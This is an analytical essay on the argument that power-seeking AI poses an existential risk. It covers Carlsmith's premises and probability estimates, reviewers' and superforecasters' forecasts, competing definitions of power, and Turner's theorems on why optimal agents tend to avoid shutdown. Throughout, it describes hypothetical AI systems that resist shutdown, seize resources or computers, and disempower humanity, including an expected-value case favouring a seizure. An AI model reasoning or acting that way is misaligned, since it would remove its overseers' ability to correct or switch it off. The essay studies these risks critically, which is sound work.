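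The hopeful result depends on what the countries believe. If one of them put the chance of extinction at 1% in every case, rushing to a world order of its own would be worth 0.99 and mutual restraint only about 0.79. Carlsmith warns that such a country might rush whatever the others did. A trillion-dollar failure could therefore make premise 5 less likely, if it convinced doubters that the danger was real. Agreement would still be difficult because no world government exists to enforce it. But frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, and governments could use that dependence to slow development if they wanted to.

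### Carlsmith's probabilities

In 2021 Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The last column multiplies them together.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
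| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Misaligned power-seeking has a high impact | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. It permanently disempowers nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of all the premises gives about 5%, and Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all the premises. If the first three premises were true, he thought there was about a one in four chance of disempowerment by this route (0.65 for premise 4 × 0.40 for premise 5 = 0.26).

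He warned readers not to put much weight on the figures. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Splitting an argument into many steps can also push the total down, because people may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true. As a partial check, he restated the argument with three premises and gave 20% to the last, which covered everything from deployment to catastrophe. In the table, the probabilities for the corresponding premises, 4 to 6, multiply to about 25%. The agreement is mild reassurance at best, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

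Carlsmith's later figures are higher. In May 2022 he raised the overall probability to more than 10%. *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (March 2023) again gave a figure above 10%, this time for the chance that he would live to see AI systems permanently disempower humanity. Most recently, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) gave the technology a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species. That claim has no 2070 deadline and does not depend on the six premises, so it is not a direct update of the 5%. He did not divide any of these later figures among the premises, so we cannot tell from them whether he had become more worried about premise 4, premise 5 or something earlier in the argument.

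### Where the reviewers differed

Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith then worked, used a form titled *Alignment report reviewer questions* to ask outside reviewers for their rough subjective probabilities on claims that it acknowledged were imprecise. Carlsmith (2021) published twelve of the reviews, two of them anonymous, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and added to the collection until 2023. The reviewers included Tarsney, Thorstad and Levinstein.

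In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, the same questions. The table shows the median of their final forecasts and the estimates of every reviewer who answered premises 4 and 5 separately. The fifth column is the product of the two answers.

| Forecaster | Date | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Both, given premises 1–3 | Catastrophe by 2070 |
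|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2021 | 90% | 95% | 86% | 65% |
| Lifland | 2022 | 90% | 80% | 72% | 30% |
| Wallace | 2021 | 95% | 75% | 71% | 2% |
| Nanda | 2021 | 63% | 64% | 40% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 2023 | 80% | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| Carlsmith | 2021 | 65% | 40% | 26% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 2021 | 40% | 50% | 20% | 3.5% |
| Garfinkel | 2021 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 2021 | 65% | 20% | 13% | 0.5% |
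| Anonymous software engineer | 2021 | 10% | 90% | 9% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 2023 | 25% | 5% | 1.3% | 1% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | 2021 | over 80% | far below 1% | below 1% | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 2021 | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.00002% |

The answers run from 10% to 95% on premise 4 and from well under 1% to 95% on premise 5. Forecasters with similar totals could also disagree about which premises were unlikely. The anonymous software engineer expected warning shots and the reactions to them to prevent high-impact failures, but thought disempowerment very likely if they did not. Wallace thought both premises likely, and his total was low mainly because he gave only a 10% chance to the first premise, that APS systems would be feasible by 2070.

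In his August 2021 answers to the reviewer questions, Aschenbrenner expected correction to be fairly easy unless progress was explosive or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. He compared misaligned AI systems to China, which he called a powerful and probably power-seeking agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, and argued that competition usually keeps such agents in check. The comparison is fair evidence that great ability does not guarantee dominance, but it is weaker evidence about AI systems, because a government needs its people's cooperation and cannot copy itself onto its rivals' computers.

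Other reviewers expected much less from correction. Kokotajlo argued that much of the optimism about the later premises depended on warning shots, and that there were many ways suitable ones might fail to occur. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, called the overall figure of 5% much too low. His own overall estimate was above 77%, though he gave no separate figures for premises 4 and 5. He thought that only systems within a narrow band of ability would be strong enough to do enormous damage but weak enough for people to correct. If the band is narrow, the large difference between a trillion dollars of damage and disempowerment may not protect people much, because systems could pass through the band quickly.

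The figures for premise 5 need careful comparison. Thorstad gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1%, so for the later questions he had to imagine a world he considered almost impossible, while Kokotajlo, who gave it 75%, was imagining something close to the world he expected.

The superforecasters allow a more telling comparison, because they gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to each of the first three premises. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith calculated in October 2023 that their medians implied about a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage from misaligned power-seeking by 2070. His own figures from 2021 imply 13.5%. For full disempowerment, the superforecasters' medians imply about 0.5% and his figures 5.4%. The chance of full disempowerment given that level of damage is therefore about 5% on their medians and 40% on his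 figures, a factor of eight.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. He did not find the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive, and he was unsure how much to trust their track record for questions about the distant future. These reasons are defensible, but they don't help settle the dispute over premise 5.

### How the two premises fare on the tests

The trillion-dollar mark makes premise 4 easier to check than a bare claim that AI systems will seek power. Economists already estimate the cost of disasters, so they could say roughly whether a large AI failure had passed the mark. They would have to decide which losses to count, and investigators would have to show that faulty objectives had caused the behaviour. Still, people who disagree about AI could agree on what kind of event would prove one of them wrong. Premise 4 is also fairly plausible given the first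 three premises. Eight of the eleven outside reviewers in the table gave it a probability of 50% or more.

Premise 4 does badly on the strength test because the bank example satisfies it without any lasting loss of human power. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 5 to reach its conclusion. Premise 5 states the disempowerment outright, so only its plausibility is in doubt, and that depends on whether attempts to correct the systems fail. The amount of damage is weak evidence of such failure, and whether anyone had managed to switch the systems off would be more useful to know.

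Premise 4 could instead set its threshold by what AI systems control. It might say, for example, that some AI systems will hold on to large computing centres or factories for a year despite serious attempts by governments to take them back. Premise 5, the step to disempowerment, would then be easier to support, because correction would already have failed once on a large scale. This version would also cover a quiet seizure, as long as somebody eventually tried to reverse it. But it would need more evidence than Carlsmith's version, because AI systems would have to win a prolonged contest with governments, while his version only requires them to do a great deal of damage, even if they then lose.

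## Control of resources, robust plans and general usefulness as three meanings of power

If the danger lies in what AI systems control, the power-seeking premise should be about control. But the premise is usually defended on the grounds that power is useful for almost any goal, and something useful for a goal may give an agent control over very little. Levinstein and Rushing based their 2023 paper on this mismatch. They call the question of what "power" means "under-explored" and propose three answers: control over resources, robustness in pursuing a fixed goal, and usefulness for many possible goals. In their view, the case for expecting AI systems to seek power is strong only for robustness, while the threat to humanity comes mainly from control over resources.

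### The three notions

Resource control power is the ability to allocate, withhold and otherwise control resources that are valuable to humanity. Levinstein and Rushing think the president of the United States has more of it than anyone else, and that institutions such as the Federal Reserve and Goldman Sachs also have a lot. They count oxygen, lithium and money as resources, and they include the ability to direct what other people decide and where they go. They exclude things that people do not depend on. An AI system that controlled all the iron on Earth would have a great deal of this power, but controlling one of Jupiter's moons might give it none, even if the moon were crucial to its plans. Someone who could become king of the world but declines has some of this power, though less than an actual king.

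An agent has goal-robust power when it is in a position to achieve its own goal in many different circumstances. Suppose two people are taking a bus to the airport and only one has money for a taxi. If the bus breaks down, she can still catch her flight, so she has more goal-robust power. The money matters here only because it lets her change her plan. Carlsmith remarks that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking", and it fits this example well.

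This kind of power matters most when a goal is distant, as in chess. In the opening, a player cannot foresee how the game will end, so she tries to control the centre of the board, which will help against most of what her opponent may do. Near the end, with few pieces left, she can often aim directly at checkmate. Whether a position is robust also depends on the agent's goal and abilities. Money is not much help to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk, and a car is not much help in getting to work on time to someone who can't drive.

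An agent has goal-agnostic power when an observer who does not know its goals would still judge it likely to achieve them. The observer may have a rough idea of those goals, for example that a stranger probably wants food or social status and probably does not want the number of carbon atoms on Earth to be prime. Because the judgement depends on the observer's beliefs, two observers can disagree about how much of this power an agent has even if they agree about its abilities and circumstances. The notion is useful for forecasting, but Levinstein and Rushing see a less direct link to existential risk, since observers' expectations will not matter to an AI system. Some theorems formalise the notion in terms of what most possible goals, or randomly generated ones, would favour.

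The three-way distinction has not become standard. Tarsney does not cite Levinstein and Rushing but notices a similar ambiguity. Power can mean an agent's ability to bring about what it desires, but predicting an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals requires a notion of power that does not depend on those goals. Thorstad, who does not cite Levinstein and Rushing either, observed as late as June 2026 that few versions of the power-seeking argument discuss the notion of power at length.

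### Cases where the notions come apart

The US presidency gives its holder enormous control over resources. It helps with many goals, from getting tasty meals to changing carbon emissions, but hinders others, such as playing professional baseball or avoiding the press. The office therefore gives only a moderate amount of goal-agnostic power, and whether it gives goal-robust power depends on what the president wants. Levinstein and Rushing expect that nearly everyone would take an easy $10 million, while many people would avoid becoming president.

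They also imagine a great mathematician who wants to spend her time proving important theorems. She needs to stay alive and have some money for food and shelter. She would cross the street for an extra $10 million. But she may well refuse to spend a large part of her life getting rich, because that would leave her less time for theorems.

The remaining case is an AI system that calculates the decimals of pi, which Bostrom used to argue that an advanced system might acquire unlimited resources. Levinstein and Rushing think the system might prefer to seed the galaxy with microbes that calculate pi and can survive in any environment. Filling the universe with computers might be the fastest way to calculate pi, but rival AI systems, alien civilisations or cosmic events could disrupt that plan.

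The table applies all three notions to each case.

| Position | Control over resources | Goal-robust power | Goal-agnostic power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The presidency, for someone who wants to play baseball | Very high | Low | Moderate |
| An easy $10 million, for the mathematician | Modest | Some, because it covers her living costs | High |
| Microbes that calculate pi, for the pi system | Low, if they leave Earth alone | High | Low, because few other goals need them |

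### The argument for agnosticism

Put in steps, Levinstein and Rushing's argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems that plan for distant goals will generally seek goal-robust power.
2. Existential risk comes mainly from resource control power, because humans would survive only as long as a system with enough of it allowed them to.
3. Whether a robust plan involves resource control depends on the system's goal, its abilities and the resources it starts with.
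4. We know too little about these to predict what the plan will be.
5. So we should be agnostic about whether AI systems will seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

The claim about goal-robust power does well on the plausibility test, since much of competent planning is looking for plans that will still work if something unexpected happens. Gallow's later paper *Instrumental Divergence* gives it some further support, using decision theory to find that rationality biases agents with randomly selected desires towards choices that leave less to chance. But on its own the claim fails the strength test, because an AI system that wanted to cure malaria would also seek a position from which it could succeed whatever happened.

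Levinstein and Rushing use the example of an agent that wants 100,000 Twitter followers to show how much depends on an agent's abilities. It could become famous first, pay people to follow it, or get very good at writing scathing posts. It could also take over the world and force people to follow it. Someone who knew only the agent's goal would find it hard to guess which it would choose. An AI system with internet access but no body might want humans around to trade with, because it would need them for physical work. Its dependence on electricity and the internet could also make a takeover harder. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argues that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, the trade-offs such systems face become much more complex.

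Levinstein and Rushing also argue that an agent needs at least four mental abilities to seek goal-robust power:

- It has goals, in the sense that it can tell how the world is from how it wants the world to be. Otherwise it could not judge whether a plan would work or whether it only wished that it would.
- It can assess the strengths and weaknesses of its plans. A traveller might try the train first because she could still take a taxi afterwards, whereas setting off by taxi would rule out the train.
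- It can work backwards from a goal to what must be true for the goal to be reached. To catch a flight, the traveller needs transport that arrives on time.
- It can keep breaking those conditions down until it finds where a plan might fail. The bus and the taxi both depend on traffic, which depends on roadworks and the time of day, while the train may depend on track maintenance.

They think two considerations from this list count against the claim that AI systems will seek control of resources. First, a system with the first two abilities will choose plans that robustly serve its particular goal, so it will seek control of resources only if a robust plan for that goal requires it. They give the microbes as an example. Second, a system that works backwards will value whatever its own plan depends on, which may look nothing like power as usually understood. The pi system needs computing power,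 but instead of trying to seize chip factories, it might try to ensure that there is an economy able to make chips, improve their designs and survive environmental damage.

Both examples are less reassuring than Levinstein and Rushing suggest. Microbes that can survive in any environment can survive on Earth, where they might destroy crops or infect people. Levinstein and Rushing themselves say that an AI system might kill humans as a side effect of pursuing its goal, just as humans kill animals when they develop land. The plan to protect the economy could also bring the system into conflict with people. If a government decided to close the chip factories, the system would have a reason to prevent it, and directing the decisions of others counts as resource control under Levinstein and Rushing's definition. A system that is good at finding where its plans might fail will also notice that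 its operators can switch it off.

### Goals that more resources always serve

The hardest case for the argument is a goal that more resources always help to achieve, such as calculating as many decimals of pi as possible. An agent with such a goal might seem bound to seek control of everything, though how common such goals will be is a separate question.

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that this does not follow, because having resources is different from pursuing them. Sharadin would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. Trying to acquire an extreme amount of resources is usually harder than trying to acquire a moderate amount, and it can fail more disastrously. The only sensible question is therefore whether the extreme attempt serves the goal better than some available alternative, and for many agents a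 moderate attempt may serve it better.

Suppose, for example, that the pi system can buy computing power through ordinary trade, which gives it a 99% chance of calculating 1 trillion decimals and a 1% chance of calculating none. It could instead try to seize the world's computers, with a 2% chance of calculating 1,000 trillion decimals and a 98% chance that people shut it down before it calculates any. Trade is a much more robust plan. But if the system values every decimal equally, it will attempt the seizure, because the expected number of decimals is 20 trillion from seizure and only 0.99 trillion from trade.

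Levinstein and Rushing acknowledge in a footnote that an agent might choose a fragile plan with a small chance of extreme success. The example of calculating as many decimals as possible suggests that such plans matter, at least for agents with goals of this kind. It also limits Sharadin's reply, which compares how likely each attempt is to satisfy the goal. This goal is never finally satisfied, so the size of the result has to count as well as its probability.

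Suppose instead that each extra decimal matters less to the system than the one before, so that 1,000 trillion are worth only ten times as much as 1 trillion. If 1 trillion decimals have a value of 1, trade is worth 0.99 and the attempted seizure only 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. The system will trade, even though more computers would still serve its goal better. But it trades only because a seizure would probably fail. Once the chance of success rises above about 10%, seizure becomes the better choice, and at 90% an attempt is worth 9.

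At that point the seizure would also be fairly robust, and the need for robustness can itself give a system reason to take control from people. The traveller's taxi money protects her from a breakdown without making the other passengers worse off, but a chess player who controls the centre protects herself partly by leaving her opponent with fewer good moves. A system may need only backups and spare parts if accidents are the main threat to its plan, but if the main threat is that people will switch it off or take its computers, the most robust plan may be to remove their ability to do so.

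For a goal of this kind, robustness leads to resource control if the system is capable enough, people stand in its way and it has no other values that weigh against overpowering them. This fits Levinstein and Rushing's claim that the outcome depends on the system's goal and abilities. But their agnosticism is harder to defend as AI improves, because one reason to expect restraint is that ambitious plans are likely to fail, and that reason steadily weakens.

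### The 25% estimate

Levinstein and Rushing are agnostic about whether an advanced system would seek and obtain control of resources in a way that threatened humanity's survival or long-term flourishing, and they consider extreme confidence in either direction unreasonable. They still give a probability in a footnote, a 25% chance that an advanced artificial general intelligence, a system that surpasses humans in cognitive ability, will pursue power in an existentially threatening way. They describe this as a personal estimate and do not show how they reached it.

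A 25% chance is a large reduction for someone who thought instrumental convergence made a dangerous pursuit of power almost certain. It covers only the pursuit of power, so the chance of catastrophe should be lower. For example, if people had an 80% chance of stopping such an attempt, the chance of a successful one would be 5%. Levinstein's review of Carlsmith's argument gave a 12% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. The two figures are compatible because the 25% includes failed attempts and has no deadline.

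By the standards of most other dangers, though, even a 5% chance of humanity losing control of its future is alarming. Tarsney writes that a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent will have power-seeking tendencies would be "more than enough to worry about", and 25% is half of that. Whether a version of the premise passes the plausibility test therefore depends partly on what people use it for. A 25% probability is too low to justify asserting that AI systems will seek dangerous power, but high enough to justify expensive precautions before anyone builds them.

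## Power as keeping options open in Turner's theorems

Even if we know too little about an AI system's goal to predict its plans, we can ask which actions would best serve most of the goals it might have. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) answered that question for a class of simple mathematical models. They proved that in many of these models, most goals favour actions that keep an agent's options open, and that these actions often include avoiding shutdown. The final version, led by Alexander Turner, appeared in 2021. Most later theorems about power-seeking build on this paper.

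### Decision processes and the formula for power

The models are Markov decision processes, which are standard in reinforcement learning, where AI systems learn from rewards. Each has a finite set of states, which are the situations an agent can be in, and a finite set of actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy yields the most reward on average.

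The agent discounts later rewards by multiplying each one by a discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, once for every step it has to wait. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward received immediately. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient, while one with γ close to 0 gives little weight to anything beyond its next state.

Turner and colleagues hold the states and actions fixed and vary the reward function, which stands for the agent's goal. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and write the formal quantity in capitals:

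POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, R) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state and R is a reward function. V(s, R) is the highest expected discounted reward, as measured by R, that the agent could collect from s onwards. E is an average over reward functions, weighted by some chosen probability distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction (1 − γ)/γ converts a total into an average per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

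Suppose γ is 0.9, the present state has a reward of 0.3, and under some reward function the agent's best plan earns 0.8 at every later step. After discounting, the later steps have a combined weight of 9, so they are worth 7.2, and adding the present reward gives a V of 7.5. Subtracting the present reward again and dividing by 9 gives 0.8. POWER is the average of this result over all the goals the agent might have, so it is formally related to Levinstein and Rushing's goal-agnostic power. The formula has no term for any other agent.

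### An agent that can shut down or stay on

Suppose an AI agent has finished a job and can either shut down or stay on. If it shuts down, it stays off forever. If it stays on, it passes through a standby state and then settles permanently into one of three activities: proving theorems, designing drugs or trading shares. Since we don't know the agent's goal, we draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution, here uniform from 0 to 1.

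A perfectly patient agent ignores the moment in standby and compares the four states where it could end up. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is optimal with probability 1/4 and staying on with probability 3/4. The POWER figures use the same random rewards. In the off state, the agent gets the reward for being off, which averages 1/2. From standby, it can choose the best of three activities, and the highest of their three rewards averages 3/4.

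| | Shutting down | Staying on |
|---|---|---|
| Places where the agent can end up | 1 | 3 |
| POWER of the state it enters first | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Chance that the choice is optimal | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The chance that staying on is optimal falls as the agent becomes less patient. At γ = 0.9, the reward for standby starts to count, and the chance falls to 72.5%. As γ approaches 0, the agent compares only standby with being off, and the chance falls to 50%.

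### What "most" means

The 3/4 depends on how we drew the rewards. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that holds for any starting reward function, so they count the ways to rearrange its rewards among the end states. Suppose a reward function gives 10 to being off, 5 to proving theorems, 2 to designing drugs and 0 to trading shares. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four end states. Being off gets the 10 in 6 of them, so a patient agent would shut down under those 6 and stay on under the other 18.

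In the 2021 paper, an action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, for every starting reward function, at least as many rearrangements of that function strictly favour the action as strictly favour the alternative. Equal numbers therefore meet the definition. But Turner and colleagues also show that when one action leaves strictly more options open, more rearrangements strictly favour it than the alternative for some starting reward functions.

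This kind of majority is a count that gives every rearrangement the same weight, not a probability. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some rearrangements than others. Counting and probability agree in the shutdown example because independent draws from one distribution make all the rearrangements equally likely.

### The two main results

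The first main result is that states with more options have more POWER for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues compare options by the patterns of future visits that an agent can bring about from each state. One state offers at least as many options as another if the agent can reproduce from it every useful pattern available from the other, after swapping the labels of some states. For example, an agent in one room might be able to stay in either of two corners, while an agent in another room can stay in only one. The first room then offers a copy of the second room's options, plus an extra one.

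The second result is that actions which keep more options open tend to be optimal. One version holds for every discount rate, but requires the possible futures after one action to include an exact copy of those after the other. Turner and colleagues admit that this symmetry is hard to satisfy. A second version covers perfectly patient agents, which care only about their long-run average reward, and compares only where they can end up. These models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent cannot leave. If the agent could instead remain in any of several other states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for a patient agent under most reward functions.

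"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" illustrates the value of keeping options open with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. The example keeps the rules of movement but drops the usual score. If going left means immediate death and going right leaves thousands of possible end states, going right is optimal for most reward functions, few of which involve eating pellets.

An optimal agent doesn't have to seek POWER, so the results are not true by definition. Suppose an agent can settle in town A, B or C. One road leads to A, from which the agent can go on to B and then to C. Another leads straight to B, from which it can go on only to C. With rewards drawn as before, a patient agent has a POWER of 3/4 in A and 2/3 in B. But it should take the road to A only if A is the best of the three towns, which has a probability of 1/3. Otherwise the stop in A is a detour. Turner and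 colleagues use an environment with these same figures to prove that the optimal choice can differ from the one that seeks POWER.

Their definition also counts abilities that agents can't use. There is a policy under which you buy next week's winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't normally say that you have the power to win. An appendix to the paper therefore gives a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about. Its example has five possible end states. An agent that acts at random gets an average reward, one that knows how to reach three of the states gets the best of those three, and one that knows how to reach all five gets the best of the five. With rewards between 0 and 1 as above, power rises from 1/2 to 3/4 to 5/6 as the agent learns more. This variant is closer to real AI systems, but the main theorems use the original definition.

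### From optimal agents to trained agents

The theorems assume that an agent acts optimally and sees the full state of the world. Real AI systems are rarely optimal at anything complicated, and they rarely see the full state. Turner and colleagues say that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". Two later papers try to narrow the gap between the theorems and real systems.

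*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, that a decision procedure is "retargetable". Such a procedure has an adjustable input, such as a utility function, and rearranging that input can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another. In the paper's version of Pac-Man, the outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple. Suppose an agent assigns them utilities of 10, 5 and 0, so it prefers death. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes it choose the apple. Every utility function that favours death therefore has two variants that favour staying alive.

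This approach also quantifies "most". If every input that leads to one choice has n distinct rearrangements that lead to the other, then inputs leading to the second choice outnumber those leading to the first by at least n to 1. In the shutdown example, n is 3. Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to training in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game. At the start of the game, a procedure that takes the action with the highest immediate reward favours the four actions other than "down" by 4 to 1. Turner and Tadepalli argue that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable, because a useful general system is one that developers can direct at many tasks.

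The added generality means that the theorem also covers agents that act at random. A Pac-Man that picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two times out of three, and it counts as retargetable. So does one that rolls a die and walks into the ghost only on a 1. These agents usually end up in the larger set of outcomes even though they have no goals, so "tend to seek power" overstates what they do. By contrast, a procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable, and the theorem does not apply to it. If developers could make a system accept shutdown just as consistently, the theorem would not apply to that system either.

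Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address training more directly. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which an agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. The game CoinRun shows why this set can contain more than one goal. Developers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

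Krakovna and Kramar then place the trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. It cannot return from there to any state it met in training, so its behaviour in training does not limit the rewards it might assign to the states ahead. In their model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can return to some other states repeatedly. If a sufficiently patient agent prefers shutdown, its reward for shutdown must therefore be higher than its reward for any of those states. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward for one of them makes the agent prefer to carry on. With n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it, and all of them fit the training equally well. The share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown is then n/(n + 1), or 3/4 when n is 3.

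To turn that share into a forecast, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set. They list both among the simplifying assumptions that later work should examine. Random choice looks unrealistic even in CoinRun. The compatible set includes goals that assign any rewards at all to the new levels, such as standing still beside the third obstacle, so a random draw would hardly ever produce an agent that runs to the end of the level, as the actual agent did. Training evidently favours goals that continue some pattern from the training levels. The agent may still avoid shutdown because it can't reach the end of a level when it is off, but that follows from Bostrom's older argument that staying on is useful for achieving a goal, not from the number of compatible goals.

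In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post that sets out the theory, and called it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do. Reward is a signal that adjusts a neural network during training. According to a footnote in the 2022 paper, it does not ensure that the network will pursue reward in new circumstances. If so, knowing what is optimal for a reward function may be of little help in predicting what a trained system will do.

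Turner says the 2022 paper treats reward functions more realistically, and Krakovna and Kramar allow the learned goal to differ from the training reward. His complaint therefore damages the 2021 results most. But all three papers describe what happens across a range of possible inputs or goals, and someone still has to show how training selects among those inputs or goals.

### Does avoiding shutdown lead to disempowerment?

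In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad raises three objections to the 2021 theorems. One is that they support the wrong premise. The argument for catastrophe needs AI systems to seek power on a scale that would disempower humanity, and Thorstad's own strict version of the premise states this explicitly. The theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad thinks shutdown avoidance belongs mostly at a later stage of the argument, because it explains why people might fail to switch off a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why any system would try.

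To bridge the gap, Turner and colleagues conjecture, extrapolating from their results, that very patient agents will accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents around them. Elsewhere in the paper, they say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER tends to disempower others.

A defender of the theorems could reply that the wish to avoid shutdown also comes before the attempt to take power and produces it, even in an agent with a harmless goal, because the most robust way for a system to stay on may be to take away people's ability to switch it off. Thorstad allows that the argument would succeed if agents saw fully disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown.

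The reply describes a real danger, but it relies on facts that the model leaves out. The agent in the shutdown example has no operators to overcome, and it stays on by choosing a different action, without penalty. A real agent might stay on by hiding one copy of itself or by making itself useful, or it might find that open defiance makes shutdown more likely. Thorstad adds, following Gallow, that disempowering people could even close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. This argument is less convincing, because an agent that controlled people could still interact with them and might have more ways of doing so.

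An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which Thorstad examined in 2024, comes closer to the harm in question. It divides the universe into regions, and a superintelligent agent moves resources between them. The agent has no objection to draining a region it is indifferent to, and it will prefer to do so if the resources would achieve more elsewhere. If humans live in that region, they lose what they depend on. But this conclusion depends on the assumption that the agent does not care what happens there, which people who worry about AI need to establish.

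### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that a trivial change to the model reverses the result. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move from any state to any other, and each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

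The shutdown example shows how easily this happens. With one off state and three activities, a patient agent with random rewards shuts down with probability 1/4. If nine dream states replace the off state, the best of the twelve end states is in Dreamland with probability 9/12, or 3/4. With 97 dream states, the probability is 97%.

Thorstad poses a dilemma for anyone who relies on the theorem. If they accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, then developers have an easy remedy and the threat would not last. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them about equally, so adding more would change little. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer. But accepting it means giving up the method of counting states, and without that method, the fact that shutdown is a single state no longer shows that agents will avoid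 it.

The second answer is surely correct about agents with goals in the outside world. An agent that wants to cure malaria gains nothing from a choice between counting sheep and counting goats. A defender of this answer might then say that developers will mostly build agents for work in the outside world, so the agents' goals will be sensitive to differences there but not to differences in Dreamland. Staying on would then offer such agents more of what matters to them. This argument is reasonable and explains why Dreamland would probably fail as a safety measure. But a defender who makes it concedes Thorstad's point about the theorem, because the argument now depends on a claim about which goals training produces.

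The same problem arises with the states in which the agent stays on. If we split "trading shares" into a thousand states, one for each company whose shares the agent might buy, the chance of staying on would rise above 99%, though the agent and the danger would be the same. The 3/4 in the original example depends on describing the agent's future as three activities and one way of being off, so it isn't an estimate of how often real systems will resist shutdown.

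### Rearranged rewards and real systems

The remaining objection is that we can learn little about any particular agent from facts about rearranged rewards. An agent whose rewards are 10 for being off, 5 for theorems, 2 for drugs and 0 for shares will shut down. It acts on its own rewards, so the fact that 18 rearrangements of them would have kept it on doesn't affect its choice. Thorstad calls this the motivational inertness of involution. An involution is a rearrangement that swaps some pairs of states and leaves the others alone.

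The count could still matter if the agent might easily have ended up with one of the rearranged goals. On this reading, which Thorstad considers the most natural, the agent is lucky to accept shutdown, and slightly different training would probably have produced one that resisted. Thorstad replies that he himself could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Three quarters of the ways to rearrange those numbers make a crime the best option, but he avoids crime because his upbringing and capacity to learn shaped his values, not because he was lucky. Inventing further crimes would increase the number of bad rearrangements without making him more likely to commit a crime.

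Counting raises a similar problem in machine learning generally. Suppose developers train a neural network on a thousand sums. Among all the functions that get those thousand right, the ones that go wrong on other sums vastly outnumber the one that always adds correctly. Networks can still learn to add, even though we would expect them to fail on new sums if we went by the count alone. Training is more likely to produce some solutions than others, and we need to know which ones before we can draw conclusions from the count.

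Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They say that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power, but that we do have information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find rewards that avoid bad incentives. Thorstad replied in the 2024 paper that this difficulty should be argued for rather than assumed. The theorem describes what would happen if nobody exercised any judgement, but we want to know what will happen given the choices human designers will make.

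Krakovna and Kramar give the defenders their best answer. Designers exercise their judgement during training, when an agent's behaviour may fit several goals that diverge later. The old lady example assumes that moral learning has gone well, but the dispute is about whether it will go well in AI systems, including in situations unlike any they trained on. Thorstad thinks that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. He may be right, but a system could understand this without acting on it, and he offers more evidence that it would understand. He points out that even existing language models reproduce many human moral judgements.

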